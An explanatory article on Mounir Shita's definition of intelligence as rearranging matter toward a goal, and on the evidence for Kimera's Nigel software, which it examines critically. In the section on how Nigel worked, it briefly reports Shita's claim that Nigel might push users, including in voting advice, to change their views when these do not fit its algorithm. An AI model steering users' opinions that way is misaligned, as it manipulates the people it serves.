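# Mounir Shita's physical theory of intelligence and Kimera's Nigel

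## Mounir Shita, Kimera Systems and the sources for the theory

Mounir Shita is a technology entrepreneur and AI researcher in Oregon who founded the Portland company Kimera Systems. His theory defines intelligence as a physical process that rearranges matter in space and time to bring about a goal. Kimera said it had built its software, Nigel, on this theory. The company launched Nigel in August 2016 and called it the first commercial artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can learn and act across the range of tasks people can handle.

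Most public information about the theory and Nigel comes from Shita, Kimera, or people who were promoting Kimera's digital tokens, so it matters who made each claim and what they were selling at the time.

### Kimera and Nigel from 2005 to 2025

Shita's first AI project, from 1997, used speech recognition. In a founder's letter, which a blog copied in July 2018 under the title *KIMERA has produced a series of videos* (2018), he called it an achievement that still fell short of "real" artificial intelligence. Kimera dates the research behind Nigel to 2005. In a company statement, *Kimera Systems Announces Game Changing Artificial General Intelligence Technology* (2017), Shita said the group decided at the outset that the brain was "just one application of intelligence, not the definition". The group looked for a definition in physics instead.

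According to Kimera's roadmap, as reproduced in a token promoter's post called *KIMERA*, an early product without AGI reached the market in 2007 under the name GoLife Mobile, and a first AGI prototype worked in 2010. Shita founded Kimera Systems in 2012. Kimera is the only source for the 2010 date, which is a large claim because it puts a working AGI two years before the company existed and six years before the launch.

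Kimera named Nigel after Nigel Deighton, a researcher from the advisory firm Gartner who worked with Shita and died in 2013. insideHPC's *Kimera Systems Delivers Nigel* (2016), which follows the company's launch announcement, lists Deighton among the technology's principal architects. In his letter, Shita mainly credits him with help on a decentralised economic model, meant to let users, developers, device makers and network operators profit from the AGI network. Shita also says they refined the technology together, so both accounts may be right.

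Kimera launched Nigel as a private beta with selected users on a Friday in August 2016, at a birthday party for the software in downtown Portland. GeekWire's news report on the event, *KImera's Nigel is born*, called the AGI claim controversial. A month later, after a first test in which users took their phones to the cinema, Kimera described Nigel as commercially deployable. insideHPC's *Nigel Artificial Intelligence Learns Common Sense Via Observation* (2016) relayed this as a groundbreaking achievement, decades ahead of what many experts expected. In June 2017 the company opened the trial to more users. Kimera Systems reported that Shita expected Nigel to eventually act as a digital mind and extend its users' own ways of thinking.

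In April 2018 Kimera issued a white paper and announced a webinar on its technology. In the announcement, Kimera (2018) called itself the first company with a working model of AGI. The white paper offered investors tokens, units of a digital currency on the Ethereum network, to raise money for bringing Nigel to market. Kimera planned to create two billion tokens and sell half of them at 0.00036 ether (Ethereum's own currency) each, which would raise 360,000 ether if they all sold.

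Kimera accepted that US law would treat the tokens as securities, and it planned to sell them in stages. A private round was open to foreign investors and "accredited" (broadly, wealthy) Americans. A second round was for foreigners only. The last round was also open to the American public, up to a total of $50 million. The private round seems to have happened, because the white paper describes it in the past tense. In July 2018, according to the promotional post *Kimera Systems*, the company was still waiting for approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and planned a global launch for 2019.

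No report has been found of how the public sale ended or of a launch in 2019. SEC filings and company registers have not been checked and might settle both points. Kimera had promised to publish its accounts every year and to continue a documentary about the company for at least a year after the sale, so a completed sale should have left some public record.

Shita continued to work on the theory and published a series of articles about it in February 2022. In the notes to *206*, the 27 May 2024 episode of the podcast AI and You, the host still introduced him as Kimera's chief executive and mentioned his upcoming book, *The Science of Intelligence*. The notes also mention a "prototype smartphone app" that had learned to silence itself in a cinema. This is evidently the ability from the 2016 test, and "prototype" is a much weaker description than "commercially deployable". The host would probably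 have mentioned it if Nigel had become a product in the meantime.

System Malfunction's *AI Critic*, an undated interview page, introduces Shita as the founder of a different venture, EraNova Global, which the host describes as a "physics-first" programme of work on intelligence. The latest dated item, *Science of Intelligence* (2025), is a listing for a talk in Portland on 3 December from AI Tinkerers, a network of meetups for people who build AI software. The listing calls Shita a physicist, whereas earlier accounts call him an entrepreneur and an AGI researcher, and it does not mention Kimera or Nigel.

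### The concepts behind the theory

People usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, a system built or trained for one kind of task. A chess program can become unbeatable at chess and still be unable to play poker. An AGI would learn both games and apply to poker anything useful it had learned from chess.

After a decade of progress, researchers still do not agree on what counts as AGI. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, compares the term to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they bring with them, and defines AGI as an artificial scientist. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them specified a definition, a test or a threshold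 of evidence. Kimera did support its claim with a definition of intelligence, but a definition alone does not provide a test that a machine can pass or fail.

Spacetime is the three dimensions of space and the one of time, which physicists since Einstein have treated as a single four-dimensional whole. A point in spacetime is called an event, and locating one takes four numbers, just as a dinner invitation needs a street, a cross street, a floor and an hour. An object that lasts forms a line through spacetime. In this picture, a cup that is on the left of a table at noon and on the right at one o'clock is a single line connecting those two events.

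The block universe is the further view that past, present and future events all exist equally within spacetime. The philosopher David Kyle Johnson argues that this view is important, and in *There is no free will in Einstein's universe* he explains what it would mean for free will and death. Plus' *Stuff happens* (2016) presents it as a consequence of general relativity, in which time is one more dimension with no special status.

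The standard argument for the view starts from simultaneity in special relativity. Two people who walk past each other in the street will disagree by days about what is happening "now" in the Andromeda galaxy, about two and a half million light years away. If there is no single shared "now", it is hard to maintain that only the present exists. Some physicists reject this conclusion and think the block is a poor metaphor for time.

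The view is hard to reconcile with talk of changing spacetime. The block contains both the cup at noon and the cup at one. "The cup moved" means only that the cup's position differs between those two times, and the block as a whole does not change.

The last distinction, between observing and intervening, comes from the study of cause and effect. Observing means finding out the state of some part of the world, and intervening means setting that state. Suppose a program has records from many phones and finds that people whose phones are on silent in the evening are very often in a cinema. A silent phone is then evidence that its owner is watching a film, but silencing a phone does not make its owner go to a cinema.

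The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps these apart. P(cinema | silent) is the probability that the owner is in a cinema given that one *sees* the phone on silent, and P(cinema | do(silent)) is the probability given that someone *makes* it silent. In the example, the first number is high, and the second equals P(cinema), the share of owners who are at the cinema anyway. One cannot work out the second number from records of this kind without already knowing something about what causes what, but one can measure it by silencing some phones at random and looking at where their owners go. The distinction matters because Kimera said both that Nigel was learning cause and effect and that it learned by observing what people did.

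### Where the theory is written down

The 2018 white paper is the main source for the theory. Its original PDF has not been found, but parts of the text survive in copies. The July 2018 blog post includes the definition, the risk notice, the token plan and Shita's letter. *Kimera*, an undated post on the blogging site Steemit, includes the passages on Nigel's architecture. The two posts match word for word where they overlap, so the copies appear accurate.

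The blog copy describes the theory only briefly. In it, Kimera says it began by asking what intelligence is, and that the answer was "the process of changing the composition of spacetime". The company adds that the theory works at the level of fundamental particles and led to a single algorithm able to solve virtually any problem. Neither copy contains an equation or any steps leading from the definition to the algorithm.

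The source for the reasoning behind the definition is *User:NickGilman/sandbox*, a draft on a Wikipedia user's page that never became a published article. The draft quotes an argument about moving a cup across a table and cites the white paper for it. The quotation is probably accurate, because another passage of the draft, on the step from particles to algorithm, matches the blog copy almost word for word. NickGilman evidently had the white paper or something very close to it.

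The draft is not independent, though. Another Steemit post, also titled *KIMERA*, lists a Nicholas Gilman as the company's chief sales officer, and the Wikipedia account is very likely his. The draft's only two references are the white paper and Kimera's April 2018 announcement. It is best read as Kimera's own description of the theory, written as an encyclopedia article, and is useful for learning what the company wanted to claim but not for checking whether the claims were true.

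The white paper is problematic as evidence because it is a sales document and its parts do not fit together well. In the main text, Kimera states that it "successfully demonstrated a fully functional AGI solution back in 2010". In the risk notice, it warns buyers that "the existence of AGI cannot be proven without substantial further development". Risk notices are cautious by design, which explains some of the gap, but a company that had demonstrated a fully functional AGI eight years earlier should not have needed that warning.

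The token terms are also inconsistent. The notice denies token holders any voting rights in the company's management and says the tokens have no intrinsic worth, while the plan gives holders two of seven board seats and backs the tokens with Kimera's intellectual property. These inconsistencies don't count against the definition of intelligence, but they are a reason not to accept the white paper's factual claims about Nigel without support from another source.

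Kimera named one outside institution, the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) in New York State. According to the white paper, RIT had done due diligence on the theory, the algorithm and the technical architecture, and would use the technology in teaching and research. In its April 2018 announcement, Kimera went further and described its scientific approach as "backed" by RIT. The white paper gives a web address for RIT's own announcement, but that announcement has not been found, so Kimera is the only source for what RIT examined and concluded. By Kimera's own account, the current implementation still had to be validated.

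The 2016 press coverage does not provide the missing information. insideHPC relayed Kimera's announcements, while GeekWire was more cautious and attributed the claims to the company.

Shita's later statements should be a better guide to his current views, but few are easy to access. AI Tinkerers restricts recent talks, including the one from December 2025, to its members. No sign has been found that *The Science of Intelligence* has been published. The aggregator entry for the 2022 series names no author. The subject of the series suggests that Shita wrote it, but this is unconfirmed.

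The remaining sources are short descriptions by sympathetic hosts. The System Malfunction interviewer, who has known Shita for more than a decade, says in a single sentence that his "Theory of General Intelligence" models a goal as a physically realizable future state. This is close to the cup example of 2018, where the goal is the cup's new position on the table. The core of the theory seems to have changed little since the token sale, though Shita's hosts no longer mention Nigel when they present it.

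## Intelligence as a change in the arrangement of matter

Shita's definition is the conclusion of a short argument, which survives in NickGilman's draft as a story about how his thinking developed. Step by step, it goes like this:

Premise 1: More intelligent life forms are better than less intelligent ones at achieving a variety of goals.

Premise 2: Achieving a goal means bringing the world into a new state.

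Premise 3: Every new state requires particles to move.

Conclusion: Intelligence is the process of changing the composition of spacetime.

Premise 1 is a starting assumption, but few AI researchers would object to it. Legg and Hutter reached a similar idea in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by collecting experts' informal definitions of intelligence and looking for what they had in common.

Shita uses the cup example to support the other two premises. Someone wants a cup on the other side of a table and moves it there. Physically, the cup is a collection of particles that now has a new location, and Shita treats this new arrangement as the achievement of the goal. He then generalises, claiming that no conceivable goal can be achieved without moving particles.

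"Composition of spacetime" is best read as the arrangement of matter. The phrase is loose physics, since matter is usually thought of as being in spacetime, not as something spacetime consists of. General relativity does connect the two, because mass curves spacetime, but a 300-gram cup slows a clock ten centimetres away by only about two parts in 10^27, far too little for any clock to detect.

The references to quantum mechanics also add little. In *Kimera Systems Announces Game Changing Artificial General Intelligence Technology*, Shita said his group found its answers in "physics, quantum mechanics and spacetime". But the cup argument uses no quantum mechanics and would work just as well if particles obeyed classical mechanics.

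Shita objected to using the brain as the model for AI because so many of its functions are poorly understood. Defining intelligence by its effects in the world has the advantage of avoiding that problem, and one can apply the definition to an octopus or a phone without asking how closely either resembles a person.

### Hard cases

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises show that achieving goals requires moving matter, but not that moving matter is enough for intelligence. A large landslide moves more rock in a minute than a person does in a lifetime, and a river carries silt to the sea all year, so the definition, taken literally, makes both intelligent.

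Shita presumably did not intend this, since the cup example is about a goal. The version worth testing restores the goal and defines intelligence as the process of rearranging matter *so that a goal is achieved*.

A thermostat seems to satisfy the definition, since it switches on a heater to warm the air to a target temperature. Some people will accept that a thermostat has a very small amount of intelligence, but then the definition needs a way to measure how small. Premise 1 offers a natural one, the variety of goals a system can achieve, which is one kind for a thermostat and thousands for a person. But the conclusion leaves out the word "variety". This omission is especially serious for Kimera, because variety separates AGI from narrow AI. A chess program that moves pieces on a real board also rearranges matter to achieve a goal, so the definition does not distinguish it from the kind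 of system Kimera said it had built.

Premise 2 fails for a museum guard, whose goal is that a painting stays where it is. If she succeeds, the painting is in the same place the next morning, and there is no new state. Shita could reply that particles move when the guard walks around, but air molecules also move in an empty gallery, at hundreds of metres per second. If any movement is enough, Premise 3 is true of everything that happens, and we learn nothing about goals from it.

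A better reply is that the guard makes a difference, because without her a thief might have taken the painting. This accounts for the guard but changes the theory. In the cup example, one compares the world before and after, but for the guard, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without her.

Luck causes a different problem. Suppose the person who wants the cup moved trips on a rug and hits the table, and the cup slides to the right spot. The person had a goal and moved the matter that achieved it, but no intelligence was involved. Conversely, a strong chess player may play very intelligently and still lose to a stronger one. Premise 1 can handle both cases because being *better at* achieving goals means succeeding more reliably, and a single outcome is weak evidence of that. The conclusion leaves out reliability as well as variety.

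A mathematician finding a proof while lying in bed is consistent with Premise 3, since charged particles move in her brain as she thinks. But when a colleague convinces himself of a faulty proof, his brain changes too, probably by about as much. The difference is that her argument is valid, which one finds out by following it, not by measuring how far particles have moved. Her proof could also exist as ink on paper or as charges in a computer's memory, and these arrangements have almost nothing physical in common.

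This doesn't refute Shita, who could say that the goal state is a very large set of arrangements, any of which counts as success. That seems right, but a physicist would need to know what the mathematician was trying to do before listing the arrangements in the set.

### Is a goal something physical?

A complete physical description of the room with the cup would give the position and velocity of every particle, but it would not identify "cup on the right" as the goal or "cup on the left" as the starting point. The passage that NickGilman quotes from the white paper relies on interpretation to make this distinction. It describes the new state of affairs as "interpreted as achievement of this goal" but does not specify who interprets it.

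Shita's more recent formula, given in System Malfunction, defines a goal as "a physically realizable future state", which helps only a little. The cup on the right is physically realizable, but so is the cup in pieces on the floor. The formula specifies what kind of thing a goal is, but not which of the countless possible states is anyone's goal. It may also exclude too much. People spent centuries trying to square the circle with ruler and compass, which is impossible, and it would be odd to say they had no goal.

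The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the computer scientist Richard Sutton offer a solution, though Shita may not like it. Dennett held that a system has goals if the best way to predict its behavior is to treat it as having them, which he called taking the "intentional stance". Nobody can predict a chess computer's next move by following the currents in its circuits, but it helps a lot to assume that the computer wants to win and will pick a good move. Sutton made a similar point in a short note on how to define intelligence, where he treated having a goal as a relation between a system and an observer. A thermostat has a goal for a homeowner, who understands it best by its outcome, a steady temperature, but not for a repairer, who has to understand its mechanism.

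This deals with the landslide, because saying that the rocks "want" to reach the valley adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity and the slope. But if Sutton is right, a definition of intelligence based on goals also depends on observers and what they find useful, so physics alone cannot provide it. Shita was looking for a more fundamental definition.

Shita could find some support in Dennett, who did not think that goals were merely a matter of opinion. Someone who tracked every particle in a room could predict the path of a hand moving a cup to the right. But they would miss a real pattern, which is that the cup would probably have ended up on the right even if somebody had blocked that hand, because the person would have used the other one.

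That pattern suggests a physical test for goals, which consists of disturbing a system and seeing whether it corrects itself. CLEA's *A RESEARCH STORY*, from a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes goal-directedness in these terms and includes hearts, thermostats and the immune cells that hunt invaders. The test doesn't depend on an observer's interests, but it is too broad. A marble in a bowl passes it by rolling back to the bottom after a push, and most people would not say that the marble has a goal.

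A stricter definition of a goal could exclude the marble. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also treat goals as states toward which a system's behaviour tends, but they connect these states to the way an organism maintains itself. An animal that fails to find food dies, so success and failure matter to the animal itself, whatever an observer thinks. The marble has no such stake, but neither does a thermostat or a phone app, and Shita needs a definition that machines can satisfy. He could still say that software has the goals its users give it, but then the physics of the software would not explain those goals.

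The observer-based account is probably the better choice for Shita. It covers both animals and machines, and AI researchers already work this way, since they usually specify the goal before they measure how well a system does. But he would have to give up the claim that the definition comes from physics alone.

### Changing a spacetime that does not change

The white paper also refers to a "new version of spacetime". This is hard to reconcile with a block universe, which as a whole never changes.

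The block universe itself could change only if there were a second time dimension, and Kimera's surviving text does not mention one. A more modest reading, that matter is arranged differently at different times, fits the block universe but also applies to a landslide.

The actual block contains a person reaching out at noon and a cup on the right at one. As with the guard, we can compare it with the block there would have been if the person had not reached out, in which the cup is on the left throughout. The cup's position depends on what the person does, even if both events are permanent parts of the same block and the person does not turn one block into the other. A believer in the block universe can therefore accept that people influence the future, in the sense that it would have been different if they had acted differently. Whether that is enough for free will is a separate dispute,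 which a definition of intelligence doesn't have to settle.

### A repair using probability

One can express this comparison as a number. The reconstruction below is not Shita's own theory, although Kimera came close to the idea. NickGilman's draft describes Kimera's network as instructing devices on how to "increase the probability of influencing changes in the environment" that bring a user closer to a goal, but it gives no formula.

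Let G be the goal state and *a* the agent's action. The agent's influence on the goal is then

influence = P(G | do(a)) − P(G | do(nothing)),

which is the probability of reaching the goal state if the agent acts, minus the probability if it does nothing. Pearl's *do* matters here because museums tend to put guards next to the paintings that thieves most want, so guarded paintings could disappear more often than unguarded ones even though each guard makes theft less likely.

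The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show how the measure behaves.

| Agent | Goal state | With action | Without | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the table | Cup on the right within a minute | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Museum guard | Painting still on the wall in the morning | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Mathematician | She has a correct proof by the end of the year | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
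| Lottery player | Player holds the winning ticket | 0.0000001 | 0 | 0.0000001 |
| Thermostat | Room stays at 19–21°C all evening | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Bulldozer and driver | Wall is down within an hour | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The guard now gets credit although nothing in the gallery changes. The lottery player gets almost none, even if the ticket wins, because the measure depends on the chance of success, not the outcome. The mathematician's score doesn't depend on how much matter her thinking moves. These are clear improvements on the original definition.

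The thermostat's score is more awkward because it is ten times the guard's. Part of the reason is that the painting was already fairly safe, which left the guard little room to help. The larger problem is that the table gives each agent's score on only one goal. If the thermostat were tested on a hundred goals and scored 0.90 on one and zero on the rest, its average would be 0.009. A person who scored 0.40 on each would average 0.40. Averaging over many goals brings back the variety in Premise 1, but somebody has to choose the goals, and a list of mostly heating problems would favour the thermostat. Legg and Hutter deal with the same difficulty in their measure of universal intelligence by fixing in advance how much each environment counts.

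Averaging over situations also helps when the intelligent thing is to do nothing. In the draft's example, a person who wants to go through a doorway first checks whether the door is open. If it is, the person is right to leave it alone, but has zero influence on that occasion. If the door is open half the time, someone who never touches doors gets through 50% of the time, and someone who looks first and opens the door when necessary gets through perhaps 98% of the time. The difference, 0.48, is the credit for looking. So the measure should apply to how an agent acts across many situations, and we may learn very little from a single action.

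The measure still doesn't separate power from intelligence. The bulldozer scores slightly higher than the person with the cup, mainly because it is heavy and has a powerful engine. One way to separate the two is to compare the driver with someone who moves the controls at random, rather than with a bulldozer standing still. Suppose random driving knocks the wall down 40% of the time. Then 0.39 of the total influence of 0.98 comes from having the machine at all, and the remaining 0.59 comes from how the driver uses it. If the task is to knock down the wall without breaking the gas pipe next to it, random driving might succeed only 2% of the time and a good driver 90%, so nearly all of the influence would come from the driver.

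This is an improvement, but the split depends on the chosen comparison. Using a novice driver instead of random controls would give different numbers. The measure also doesn't account for how an agent comes to act well. A machine following instructions somebody else wrote would score the same as one that worked them out for itself, as long as both did equally well on the chosen goals. One could test for this difference with a wider variety of goals, including some that whoever wrote the instructions had not foreseen.

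None of these repairs refers to particles or spacetime. The formula would work just as well for a cup in a computer game, where "on the right" is a number in memory. The game runs on physical hardware, but knowing which electrons moved would not help anyone judge the player. Physics still limits what an agent can do and determines the probabilities in any real case. However, the definition is one of *intelligence* because it includes a goal, a comparison with other possible actions, reliability and variety. Shita's premises include goals and variety and hint at reliability, but his conclusion includes none of the four.

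### A reported later version

Shita may since have moved in this direction, but the evidence is poor. Two machine-made podcasts, PodLM's *The Future of AI* and *The Future of AGI*, describe a later theory in which intelligence is the ability to predict the future and act on the causal chains that lead to it. They also mention a "flexible block universe" that lets intelligent agents influence events, a new particle called the "causalon" that carries this influence, and two measures called the Comprehension Factor and the Temporal Comprehension Factor. Neither podcast gives an equation, a predicted property of the particle or a way to calculate the measures. No text by Shita on these ideas has been found, so the podcasts are only leads to follow up and don't establish what he believes.

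If the description is accurate, adding prediction and causes would improve the theory by excluding the landslide and the lucky fall. The causalon looks unnecessary, because agents can make a difference in an ordinary block universe. It would also be a much bolder claim than anything in the 2018 argument, because a new force-carrying particle should have effects that physicists could look for. The French physicist Philippe Guillemant has used the phrase "flexible block universe" since at least 2019 for his own proposal, in which a future that already exists can still change. There is no evidence that either man took the phrase from the other.

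## How the theory was said to shape Nigel, and what Nigel did

Kimera based its product directly on the definition. If every goal amounts to a change in the world, it reasoned, then getting home from dinner and curing a disease are the same kind of problem. A program that learned which causes bring about which changes could work on both, without a separate method for each. Kimera called this a single-algorithm approach. *Rochester Institute of Technology backs Kimera's Quantum Mechanics based approach* (2018), Kimera Systems' announcement of its webinar, called the method a "space-time expansion algorithm" but did not explain what expands or how.

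The reasoning has a gap, because a description that fits all goals is not a method for achieving them. Everything a computer does consists of changing bits in memory, but knowing this doesn't help anyone write a program that translates Norwegian. General methods are also easy to find if speed doesn't matter. For example, trying every combination will eventually open any combination lock. The definition doesn't help with the hard part, which is finding a general method that works with the time and data available.

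The announcement also quotes Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who thinks that inventing a "master algorithm" would be among the greatest advances in the history of science. Domingos was talking about a hypothetical algorithm, and the quotation doesn't mention Kimera, although it looks like an endorsement.

### Devices, agents and nodes

Kimera planned to run the software in three layers, listed in NickGilman's draft. The bottom layer would run on phones and other devices. In the middle layer, each user would have a personal agent, an open-source program that the user could host anywhere on the network. The top layer would be the AGI node, which Kimera would host at first and others could host later.

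The draft compares the node to a brain, and apps, content and online services to body parts. The node would work out what has to change in a user's surroundings and direct the right apps and services to change it, as a person's brain directs the muscles that open a closed door. After dinner, for example, it might order a cab to the right address before the user asked. Users would decide how much their agents could do on their own. When an agent could not act on its own, the node would send the user a suitable app, which would also save the app's developer from paying for marketing.

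The comparison with the brain only describes a division of labour, so it doesn't really contradict Shita's earlier rejection of the brain as a model for AI. Its weakness is that it gives all the difficult work to the node without explaining the node.

The company's few remarks about how the node works internally are also hard to reconcile. In 2016, insideHPC relayed that Nigel had no centralised "brain" and learned through "an ever-growing neural network with nodes". In June 2017, according to *Kimera Systems Announces Game Changing Artificial General Intelligence Technology*, Shita said the approach "has no DL in it", meaning deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The 2016 phrase may have been a loose name for a network of connected phones, or the neural network may have had few layers.

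Kimera does not appear to have published the algorithm, even in outline, or a result on any benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing programs). It also did not explain how Nigel represented a goal. This last omission is the most serious one for Shita's theory, which uses goals to distinguish intelligence from other physical processes, such as landslides.

In *Nigel*, a BBC news feature on whether software could advise voters, Shita said that Nigel tries "to figure out your goals" and is constantly "assimilating paths to the future" to reach them. But people's behaviour is an unreliable guide to their goals. Someone who wants to lose weight may still eat crisps every evening, and a program that learned only by watching them would learn to order crisps. Shita seems to have recognised some version of this problem, since he told the BBC that Nigel would adopt its user's views but might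 also push the user to change them "if things don't add up in the Nigel algorithm". He did not explain how the algorithm would determine when to do so.

### Muting phones in the cinema

Kimera began its best-known demonstration by telling its private testers to take their phones to the movies. According to Kimera's announcement on Business Wire, the company used no special programming, "only some guidance provided to beta testers", and Nigel learned to dim and silence phones when people entered a cinema. Kimera Systems said in June 2017 that Nigel learned this from three days of observation and then silenced phones in cinemas anywhere in the world. A promoter wrote in *Kimera Systems* that the first test took place in Portland and a later one at cinemas in several countries.

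All of this seems to come from Kimera, which did not report how many people took part, how many visits they made, or how often Nigel silenced a phone whose owner wanted it on. It also didn't disclose the guidance. The promoter wrote that testers did what they normally do, but if Kimera had reminded them to silence their phones, the three-day result would be very weak evidence.

*Nigel AGI*, another promotional post on Steemit, describes the mechanism most fully. It describes "subnets" that pair causes with effects. Here the cause is entering a cinema, which Nigel detects from the phone's location. There are six possible effects: the owner mutes the phone, dims the screen, does both, turns the volume up, turns the volume up and dims the screen, or does nothing. As data comes in, Nigel's confidence in some pairings grows higher than in others. Once its confidence is high enough, Nigel sends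 a "hypothesis" to the phone, which carries out the effect.

Simple counting could do this. Suppose Nigel had data from 50 visits, and people muted their phones on 37 of them and dimmed their screens on 29. A program that copies whatever people did on more than half of the visits would mute the next phone and dim its screen. Twenty-five testers going twice each could supply that data in three days.

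A map that labels buildings by type would also explain the spread to other cities, because a rule about cinemas would then apply to every cinema on the phone's map. Kimera made the more impressive claim that Nigel had observed for itself that a cinema is a *type* of location. Kimera could have tested this by sending people to a cinema missing from the map.

People mute their phones in cinemas because ringing disturbs the audience. The counting program has no information about audiences or disturbance, but it would still act correctly in an ordinary cinema, where the rule and the reason lead to the same action. At a drive-in, it would mute the phone even though everyone sits in their own car and ringing would bother very few people. At a funeral, it would do nothing, while a person who knew the reason for the rule would silence the phone without first having to watch other mourners. A projectionist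 is a weaker example, since a personal agent could learn from that user's own habits that calls are welcome at work. Kimera reported no test at a drive-in, a funeral or anywhere else that would distinguish following the rule from knowing the reason.

The mechanism as described also has no goal. The audience muted their phones to watch a film in peace, and Nigel copied them. Even if the demonstration went exactly as Kimera reported, it isn't an example of intelligence in Shita's sense unless Nigel had some representation of what the muting was for.

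### What Pearl's account would require

In a post in *Kimera Systems*, the promoter linked this method to Judea Pearl, whose *The Book of Why* had just come out, and claimed that Pearl called such a model a "Deep Causality Network". Pearl usually uses the terms "causal diagram" and "structural causal model". The post contains no comment from Pearl on Kimera.

Pearl's third level, after observing and intervening, consists of counterfactual questions about what would have happened in a particular case if somebody had acted differently. Observations alone do not determine the answers to these questions or the effects of interventions.

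The cinema rule needs only an association, the share of people who mute their phones on entering. Shita criticized his competitors on similar grounds. He called deep learning "a pattern recognition" in 2017 and had "little to no hope" that it would turn into AGI, though he was open to being wrong. Lei, Wu and Baehr (2026), in *HCP-DCNet*, likewise argue that deep learning has no model of causality and can't answer "what-if" questions. Their criticism is fair for a program that counts muted phones, but too sweeping for today's language models, which answer many such questions well.

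Interventions matter once the program has to achieve something. *Nigel AGI* describes an imagined future use in which a user has to lose 20 pounds before a wedding in six months and asks Nigel for a diet and exercise plan. Nigel would have to predict how a plan would affect this user. As an example with invented figures, suppose that half of all users are strongly motivated to lose weight, and that Nigel is deciding whether to recommend a calorie-counting app.

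| Users | Share who use the app | Lose weight with the app | Lose weight without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Unmotivated | 20% | 20% | 10% |

Of the people who use the app, 80% are motivated, so 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% of them lose weight. Of the people who don't use it, 20% are motivated, so 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18% lose weight. A program that only observed these people would estimate that the app raises the chance of losing weight by 34 percentage points.

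Most of this gain comes from motivation. To remove it, Pearl's method weights the two groups by their share of *all* users, not their share of the app's users:

P(loses weight | do(app)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

P(loses weight | do(no app)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

The app's real effect is therefore 10 points, less than a third of the observed difference. Nigel could make this calculation only with a measure of motivation and prior knowledge that motivation affects both app use and weight loss, and a phone's location and volume setting provide neither.

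The alternative is to experiment, which Nigel was well placed to do because it could change settings on people's phones. *Nigel AGI* mentions "tested hypotheses". On the most favourable reading, Nigel muted a phone and then checked whether the owner turned the sound back on. That would be an intervention, but it would only measure whether people tolerated the change. Kimera was more cautious than its supporters about Nigel's progress. In June 2017, ten months after the launch, it still listed a "general understanding of cause and effect" among the things it expected Nigel to develop over the next year.

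### A text message, a menu and a babysitter

Nigel's reply to a text message is the demonstration that sounds most like understanding. Kimera had installed Nigel on the phones of everyone due at a meeting. Someone who was running late texted a colleague, "Is everyone there?" The colleague's phone was on silent, so Nigel checked the other attendees' locations and calendars and answered, "Everyone is here except you." GeekWire reported this at the launch as an early internal test, based on Kimera's account. Kimera later listed it as a milestone of the private beta, although the test took place before the beta began.

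A programmer could produce the same reply with a short script that recognises the question, finds the current meeting in the calendar, compares the attendees' locations and fills in a template. To rule out a script, Kimera would have had to show Nigel answering questions nobody had prepared it for, such as "Should I still come?" We have some reason to suspect a script or something like it. Kimera hoped in 2017 that Nigel would learn to read and write at elementary-school level within a year, so Nigel presumably could not yet read messages in general. And if Nigel learned to reply by observation, it must have seen people answer similar questions, but Kimera mentioned no earlier examples.

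The menu test took place at Super Mobility Week, a trade show in Las Vegas. When a person paused in front of a restaurant, Nigel displayed only the dishes that suited their tastes and sensitivities, as insideHPC relayed. This requires the phone's location, a copy of the menu and a filter. Learning the preferences is more interesting, but Kimera gave no figures for how much observation Nigel needed or how often it got them wrong. By 2017, Kimera said that Nigel recommended one or two restaurants instead of listing the nearest 20, and considered things like a skipped morning run. An ordinary recommendation program could do this by scoring each restaurant and lowering the scores for heavy meals on days without exercise.

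In the babysitter example, also from 2017, a man at dinner with his spouse rejected every call except one from their babysitter. The next time the couple went out, Nigel silenced all calls but the babysitter's. Kimera took this as a sign that Nigel was starting to learn the concept of "a date". Nigel would behave the same way if it followed a much simpler rule of letting through, in a restaurant, only the callers the user answered there last time. The two explanations would lead to different behavior if the couple hired a new babysitter or the man went to the same restaurant for a business lunch, but Kimera described neither case.

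The examples of the late friend and the menu had been part of Kimera's sales pitch for years. Engadget's *Kimera Systems wants your smartphone to think for you* describes a phone that suggests a meal when its owner walks into a restaurant, and another that sends an alert when a friend's bus is late. Kimera claimed in 2017 that the algorithm contained no code for specific uses. That may be true, but Kimera had promised these two features to backers and so had a reason to write code specifically for them.

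An Engadget article also casts doubt on Kimera's claim that it had a working AGI in 2010. It compares Kimera's idea with Google Now, an assistant Google introduced in 2012, and reports that Kimera was raising money for the software it needed to "start testing its vision".

### Transfer from any domain to any other

In 2017 Kimera said Nigel could transfer learning from one domain to any other. According to the 2018 announcement, anything Nigel learned "can be applied wherever it has value". Product Hunt's app listing, *Nigel AGI*, modestly describes Nigel as "a knowledge-based AI assistant for your phone" but also claims that it can comprehend any domain.

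The reported evidence is much narrower. Going from cinemas in Portland to cinemas elsewhere means applying the same rule to the same kind of building. Transfer between domains would mean, for instance, that Nigel learned about silence in cinemas and then muted a phone in a concert hall without having observed anyone there. Kimera published no examples of this kind. The words "wherever it has value" also make the claim very hard to test, because Kimera could explain any failure to transfer by saying that the lesson had no value in the new setting.

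The theory may make transfer harder to explain. A cinema and a concert hall are alike because both contain people who are trying to listen, a similarity of purpose that a list of particle positions would not reveal. If Nigel did transfer lessons between domains, it must have used a description of the world far more abstract than the one in Shita's definition. That description would be the most valuable part of the design, but Kimera didn't publish it.

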